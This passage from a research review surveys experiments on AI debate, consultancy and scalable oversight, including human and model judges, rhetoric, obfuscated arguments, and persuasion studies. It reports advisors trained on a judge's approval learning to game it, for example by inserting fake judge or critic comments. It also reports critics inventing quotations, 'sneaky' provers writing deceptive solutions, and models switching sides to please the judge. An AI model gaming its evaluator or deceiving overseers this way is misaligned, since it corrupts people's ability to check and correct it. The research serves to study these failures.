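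A lone consultant often persuaded judges even when it was wrong. When it contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the consultant was right, so a switch was weak evidence that the new answer was correct. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies and 8.6 percent of debates.

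In the version of the study that Rahman and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, people also judged claims about climate change. Across the two topics, they were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

### Debating unfamiliar facts

Judges in the COVID-19 study had lived through the pandemic and probably knew some of the claims already. Carro and colleagues wanted judges who knew little about the topic, so their 2026 study used obscure scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. It had no text hidden from the judges and no way to verify a quotation, so its only advantages over them were greater knowledge and skill in arguing.

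The study collected one judgement from each of 507 participants. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic, read a debate about them, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

Among the 92 people who only read a debate and then answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. More people switched answers after questioning the consultant (43 percent) than after reading the debate (25 percent). Average confidence also rose more with the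 consultant, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with the debate, from 58 to 68.

There is fairly good evidence that debate moved people toward the right answers. The evidence about their final accuracy is weaker, because 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and in groups this small the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance. No subject expert had checked the researchers' true and false statements.

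Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had corrected their broader understanding of supersonic flight, for example, they should have done better on that question too. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on their first question, but this gain is again too small to rule out chance.

### Voting, confidence and discussion

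Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted 216 of the judgements into groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. The second figure was the best final result for human judges in the study, and meant that two more groups out of 72 were right than under simple voting.

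Voting makes the effect of debate look larger than it was for individuals. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right about 48 percent of the time before the debate and 59 percent after it. A majority vote tends to lower accuracy when most judges are wrong and raise it when most are right. Three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time will produce a correct majority about 63 percent of the time. More accurate judges gain more from voting. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote of up to six judgements on each question, accuracy after debates rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent.

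A judge could also act only when she feels sure. When Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75 percent confident, they were right 94 percent of the time. This covered about two-thirds of their verdicts on debates they had only read. Confidence was less reliable in Carro and colleagues' study, where about 28 percent of judgements had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and a quarter of those were wrong.

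Discussing the question with others did not help judges. Some discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Among those who had started with the wrong general belief, accuracy stayed at 48 percent while average confidence rose from 63 to 68. Other judges discussed the question with two language models that took opposite sides, and their accuracy rose by less than three points, which could be chance. Discussion had helped a great deal with Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, where anyone who saw the answer could show the others why it was right, but nobody in these groups could prove what American policy on supersonic flight had been.

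### Models as judges

Developers would like models to judge debates because training requires far more verdicts than people have time to give. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, all weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. Only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after reading the debates, improving from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

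The researchers also imitated people's prior opinions by telling models to hold a true or false general belief. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

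Other studies found model judges more useful. Rahman and colleagues gave models the beliefs and backgrounds of particular kinds of people. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Their models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain, whereas Khan and colleagues' models could not have known what happened in the stories.

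Panels of models did better when the members differed. After seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, a drop that could be chance. Seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 percent. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so they cannot say which kind of variety helped. When three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. These results fit Goldman's argument that a second opinion adds little if it comes from someone who would make the same mistakes.

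### How much error remains

Debate usually left people with fewer errors than consultancy, but they still made many.

| Experiment | Who argued | Extra material the debaters had | Wrong after debate | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 16% | 26% |
| Michael and colleagues | Language models | The story | 22% | 20% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 12% | 22% |
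| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 30% | 40% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 42% | 51% |

Judges made the most errors after debates involving the strongest debater in the table. But the questions and judges also differed, so this does not show that better debaters make debate worse. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues' judges read one debate about a subject they barely knew and had nothing to check the claims against. The minister is more like the second group, although she has more time and help.

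In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped most the judges who began with the wrong general belief, but they still did worse than a coin toss. The accuracy of these 45 judges rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, while that of the 47 who began with the right belief rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Weighted voting did not close the gap, since groups in which most members had started with the wrong belief also finished at 44.4 percent. Judges could not have used their own confidence to tell whether they had begun with the right belief, since after the debate those who had begun with the wrong one reported an average confidence of 70 out of 100, and those who had begun with the right one reported 66.

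## What leads the judge of a debate to the wrong answer?

When judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had usually quoted the wrong passages from the story. Better debaters should make that mistake less often. But judges can also choose the wrong answer when the honest debater argues well, and some causes of those errors would remain no matter how good the debaters became.

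### Rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical techniques could win debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Both models had read the story and neither could invent evidence, but the judges read only the debate. Each model presented facts that favoured its side, argued its case, and then rebutted the other's.

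The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques. In the anchoring versions, the debater kept returning to the facts in its opening so that the judge would interpret everything else based on them. Other versions contained fallacies, such as generalising from one incident or attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim. A third set added legal or technical jargon, and a fourth made the case longer with an extra supporting reason. Each technique appeared equally often on the true side and the false side, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of arguing for the truth.

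The experiment used 64 rewritten debates and four unaltered ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the debater who accused the culprit. The techniques moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's side 66.9 percent of the time when that side used a technique and 49.7 percent of the time when the other side did, and the shift is half of that difference.

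The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for extra length. None was statistically significant alone, since each came from only about 75 people, and there was no evidence that one technique worked better than another. Oddly, the whole shift came from debates in which the second speaker used a technique. People chose the first speaker's side in 70.8 percent of the unaltered debates, and no more often when the first speaker used a technique. This may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged unaltered debates.

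Liu and colleagues had screened the rewritten debates before any person saw them. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one of the models, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection, so the screened debates may be close to what a judge would face.

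A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the rewritten arguments. The researchers kept its speeches from the unaltered debate, so it could not point out a new fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through these replies. The experiment shows that people respond to such rhetoric while reading a debate, but an opponent who could object might have removed some of the effect.

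People were poor at noticing the techniques. About 55 percent reported some bias in the rewritten debates, but so did 49 percent of those who read unaltered ones. Only 30 percent could say which side was using a technique, and 11 percent could name it. Those who identified the side chose it less often than other people did, 48 percent of the time compared with 63 percent. But they were no more accurate, because the side using the technique was right about as often as it was wrong. Warning judges about jargon could likewise make them more suspicious without making them more accurate if honest debaters used it too.

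Rhetoric also accounts for few of the mistakes in this study. Judges picked the debater who accused the real culprit about 51 percent of the time, whether or not the debate had been rewritten. In one story, a guest in pointed heels steals a diamond necklace and leaves marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the 34 judges who based their choice on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those who were wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. This is a weak inference from a true fact, and a debater can suggest it without any special technique.

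### When the judge can already see the evidence

Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, so a debate gave them evidence as well as arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. It used nine sets of questions, and in three of them the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, programming, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and its only possible disadvantage was lesser ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of equal or lesser ability judged.

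When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but judges did even better when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 improved slightly on the text questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not clearly improve, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. These models are old, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers had trained them mostly to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

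An opponent can also talk the judge out of a right answer. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the cases where a model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Such answers were right on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, so an opponent that must disagree is usually arguing for something false. When the model had an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the hidden-article questions, they were less accurate than with a single advisor that chose its own answer.

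When the advisor is usually right, an opponent who misleads the judge only occasionally can still lower the judge's overall accuracy. Here the advisor is wrong on only 12 questions in 100. If an opponent made the judge reject one in ten of the right answers, accuracy would fall by 8.8 percentage points. To make up for this, the opponent would have to expose an additional 73 percent of the wrong answers.

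One remedy is to let the critic agree with the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues had one model propose an answer and argue for it, while a critic decided for itself whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the same proposer argued without a critic. The questions were programming problems and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A weaker model, which could see the question and the answer, judged whether the answer was correct.

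The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed set of cases it judged correctly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
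|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. The first gain is less certain than it looks because it shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

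Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing to add. Second, the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check. For example, if the critic says that a program gives the wrong result for a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input. The judges in the unsuccessful pairings often just noted that the two models disagreed and decided which to believe. They also did less of their own checking when there was a critic.

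These results complicate Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In every pairing, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two pairings where debate had no effect. Debate's effect depended on whether the critic checked answers better than the judge did.

The conditions are still a hypothesis drawn from five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so nobody can say which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. The second condition is hard to meet outside programming and puzzles. If a critic told the minister that the domestic chip industry was two years behind rather than four, she might be able to check only by asking someone else to testify.

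Longer debates do not seem to help. Elasky and colleagues' successful judges gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether or not they saw any rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found three rounds no better than one. Irving and colleagues had expected later replies to matter, as in their example of the passport and the expedited service. Perhaps later replies would matter more if developers trained debaters to use them, which neither Elasky's group nor Kenton's did.

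### A flaw that nobody can find

In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, Alice keeps splitting her false count in two, and Bob wins because he can tell which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when he can't tell. They called the result an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can find with reasonable effort.

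Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime, when it is 83 times 97. If a number of this size is not prime, it has a factor between 2 and 89, so Alice divides those 88 numbers into eight ranges of eleven and says of each range that it contains no factor. Seven of her eight statements are true. The judge has time to check only one range, and Bob chooses which one.

With a calculator, Bob would soon find 83. If the number had hundreds of digits, both debaters could still use a quick test to learn that it was not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. Bob would know that one of Alice's statements was false and would have to guess which. With eight ranges, he would guess wrong seven times in eight, and each time the judge would find no factor and side with Alice. For a number that long, the ranges would have to be split many more times before the judge could check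 anything, so Bob's guesses would almost never lead to the factor.

The judge cannot solve this problem by distrusting long arguments. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice might give the same list of ranges, and any range the judge checked would again contain no factor. The debate looks the same in both cases, so the judge learns nothing from it. In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but most questions have no such shortcut. Arguments of this kind also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning them.

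*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they break up that part the same way until they reach something the judge can check. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains the size of the error, and if she was wrong, she loses that amount. Earlier rounds carry smaller rewards, based on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with one another.

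In the example, Bob can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and still give each range a 0.875 chance of containing no factor. Alice picks a range and says that 0.875 is too low. Seven times in eight, the judge finds no factor and Alice gains 0.125. The other time, she loses 0.875. She gains nothing on average unless she knows something about where the factor is, so Bob no longer loses for failing to find a flaw that Alice cannot find either.

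Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her from gaining by it on average. They also proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, if her argument meets two conditions. If those conditions hold and training settles into an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, Alice gives the right answer almost all the time. Developers could tell if the conditions had failed, because Alice's average reward would stay below a known level.

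One condition is that the honest Alice can correctly answer every question her argument might be divided into. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

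Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. Her claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. Her claim about the prime number is much less stable. It fails if just one range contains a factor, so ρ is 8 with eight ranges and would be 100 with a hundred ranges.

An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose, even if every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject both. An argument for the treaty that needed all thirty of its forecasts to come true would fail the condition, while one that needed only half of them would pass. That seems a sensible standard for a minister even without a debate.

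The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the last, small question correctly, so it does not cover a judge who is swayed by jargon at that point. The method may also be hard to use in practice. Bob's effort can grow about eightfold with each extra part in a step, so Alice can split her claim into only a few parts at a time. The reward that an honest Alice can count on shrinks with every round. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, it would be 1/4,096, which developers might struggle to detect in training. An earlier version of the theory defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

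### Speaking order and the debaters' own opinions

When debaters take turns, the second speaker in each round can answer an argument the opponent has just made, and nobody can answer the last speech. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and contested opinions, Carro and colleagues found a large advantage for the second speaker. Four models debated one another on 145 questions, with a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings.

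Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in their judges' accuracy between debates in which the sides took turns and debates in which they wrote at the same time. This result is compatible with a bias towards the second speaker. If the true side speaks second in half of the debates, the bias will help it about as often as it hurts it, so average accuracy can stay the same even if many verdicts depend on the speaking order.

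People in the detective study seemed to favour the first speaker. They were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. The six model judges that read the same four unaltered debates chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts, so the debates did not obviously favour whoever spoke first.

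Kenton and colleagues think that randomising which answer comes first is enough for training, since the errors then average out over thousands of debates. Averaging does not help someone who needs one good verdict. The minister could ask both advisors to write at the same time, then give half her staff the arguments in one order and half in the other. If the two halves disagreed, she would know that the order was influencing them. This would not work if the advisors took turns, because their replies would no longer make sense when reordered.

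Carro and colleagues' models won debates more often when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand. However, a second model judge, GPT-5-chat, preferred their arguments for the other side, and those arguments contained more evidence and examples. The researchers take the wins as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

One proposed explanation for GPT-5-chat's preference is that arguing against one's own opinion takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. The wins may have a simpler explanation in the opinions of the first judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. If the models mostly share moral views, a debater arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's, and could win with a weaker argument.

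Debaters who can choose their side may not argue for what they believe. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model as someone who disagreed with it, then asked which side it would defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, though they rarely chose to argue against their own opinion when they had no information about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent. An advisor that has guessed what the minister wants may therefore choose to argue for it, and a critic who is allowed to agree might do the same.

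## Do persuasiveness and correctness come apart as advisors grow more capable?

An advisor that gets better at arguing may convince the judge of more true answers, more false ones, or both. Researchers measure this in different ways, so the findings of two studies can seem to conflict only because the studies used different measures.

### Three ways to score the result

Suppose the minister receives many recommendations from her advisor, and half of them are right. She accepts 70 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. A new version of the advisor argues better, and she now accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

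| Measure | Old advisor | New advisor |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (share of wrong recommendations she accepts) | 20% | 40% |
| Truth advantage (share of right ones she accepts minus share of wrong ones) | 50 points | 55 points |
| Judge accuracy (share of all her verdicts that are correct) | 75% | 77.5% |
| Evidential ratio (share of right ones she accepts divided by share of wrong ones) | 3.5 | 2.4 |

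Her accuracy rises because she accepts 25 more of every 100 right recommendations and only 20 more of every 100 wrong ones. But she also accepts twice as many wrong ones as before, and her acceptance is now weaker evidence that a recommendation is right, since 70 percent of those she accepts are right, down from 78 percent. Her rejections are more informative, since 92 percent of the recommendations she rejects are wrong, up from 73 percent.

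If signing a bad treaty would do far more harm than passing up a good one, she should prefer the old advisor even though she is less accurate with it. The new advisor raises her accuracy only if more than about 44 percent of its recommendations are right. If only 20 percent were right, switching to the new advisor would lower her accuracy from 78 to 67 percent.

Training can also change how often the advisor is right. A minister who accepts every recommendation does well with an advisor that is nearly always right, even if she cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Some experiments therefore report the advisor's accuracy, which can rise while the judge's accuracy falls.

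An advisor may become more persuasive because its developers reward it for winning a judge's approval, tune or instruct it to persuade, or make it more capable in general.

### Rewarding the judge's approval

An advisor trained on a judge's approval can earn more of it by being right more often or by exploiting the judge's errors. Researchers call the second judge hacking. Wen and colleagues found that small models trained this way misled people more often without becoming much more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking when the judge is a weaker model.

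The advisor was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The advisor wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the advisor's reward was the share of them in its favour. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The advisor solved slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

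With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the advisor's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily. The advisor learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 percent almost all did. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

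In the other version, a critic read each solution and argued that it was wrong, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The same model played advisor and critic, and the critic received the share of the verdicts that the advisor lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that as training continued. An advisor trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

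A two-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop training.

The critic helped only after the researchers limited its critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error.

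### What the players learned

The researchers told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, because it received no reward for doing so. It pointed out steps that the advisor had skipped and also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic told instead to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

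The researchers also told the advisor to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training with rewards brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is a mild test, because a model that follows an instruction to mislead may be easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead during training.

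In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A lone advisor exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic improved the judge's accuracy, and letting the advisor reply to the critic raised it further, almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a critic. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. Earlier studies had also found little benefit from extra rounds of debate, but their debaters had not trained to use them.

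Both sides argued badly in the debates with the weakened judge. Without a reply from the advisor, the critic often bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals. When the advisor could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after the reply, so accuracy improved.

When the researchers trained a critic on the answer key, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but this did not make it good at convincing the judge. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.

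They also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The advisor trained on the answer key became much worse at carrying its gains over to new problems, while the one trained on the judge's approval lost less. They suggest that judge hacking spreads so easily because a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, while different problems require different mathematics. For example, an advisor that finds a phrase the judge always trusts can use it on every problem.

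Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another group, which used smaller models and easier mathematics problems. The advisor's accuracy rose there too, but the judge's fell as the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Sometimes the critic agreed with a solution at first and attacked it only in its last speech, when the advisor could no longer answer. The advisor still gained from solving problems correctly, because a correct solution had the best chance of being accepted.

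### The judge's ability or the gap?

How fast an advisor learns to exploit a judge could depend on the judge's ability alone or on its ability relative to the advisor's. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The models were rewarded for approval from one of several judges, which saw each solution but not the correct answer.

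The table shows four of the 12 advisor-judge combinations. In all four, the advisor was the smaller model, and the figures come from problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Judge's approval before | Judge's approval after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
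| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |

The judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by at most four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, a gain small enough to be chance. When he rewarded the larger advisor for correct answers instead of approval, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge's reward caused the lack of progress. The smaller advisor made no clear progress with either reward, perhaps because the training run was too short for it to learn much.

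The wrong solutions that judges accepted were mostly fluent. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The advisor worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted the solution, although it could have found the error by adding the three numbers.

In both comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its advisor was fooled sooner. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the lead determined how quickly a judge is fooled. In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small advisor than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger advisor, but the small advisor reached the threshold for fooling its judge after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the larger one. Judges that were better at recognising correct solutions at the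 start ended up accepting fewer wrong ones.

Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as their advisors, so the results may not extend to a judge who is far less able than her advisor. If they did, the minister would gain more from getting better at checking arguments than from choosing a less capable advisor.

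### Training solutions that people can check

An advisor can become harder to judge even when nobody rewards it for being convincing. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

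The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They instructed the model to act either as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or as a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and used it to train the provers again.

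Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate. People also judged those solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the model's original ones and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

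The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one small flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these wrong solutions in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore made a model's work easier or harder for people to judge correctly, depending on what the researchers rewarded.

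The method worked when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

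Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to reward the provers and to teach the verifier which solutions were wrong. Kenton's group trained without one. A developer could use Kirchner's method to train an advisor to write checkable arguments about mathematics and hope that the habit carries over to treaties, but could not use it on treaties themselves, because they have no answer key.

### Tuning an advisor to persuade

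Some developers may want persuasion for its own sake, for a political campaign or an advertisement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model more persuasive and how this affects its accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models that argued for a position on a political issue, and rated their agreement with the position before and after. The positions were mostly matters of opinion, so the researchers could not score them as right or wrong. Instead, they used another model to check 466,769 factual claims that the models had made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

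Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which was 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its accuracy was about 12.5 points lower.

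The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn of the conversation, they had the persuader write at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate earlier successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

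False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and with the total number of claims held constant, the number of false ones had no detectable effect. A model instructed to use fabricated information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models under pressure to produce many facts may run out of true ones that support their case.

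In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16 percent. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore heard about seven times as many false claims as the average participant, and more than three times as many true ones.

### Out-persuading experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who persuade for a living or in competition. The attitude experiments again used British policy issues, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The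 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and cited more facts, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

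Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

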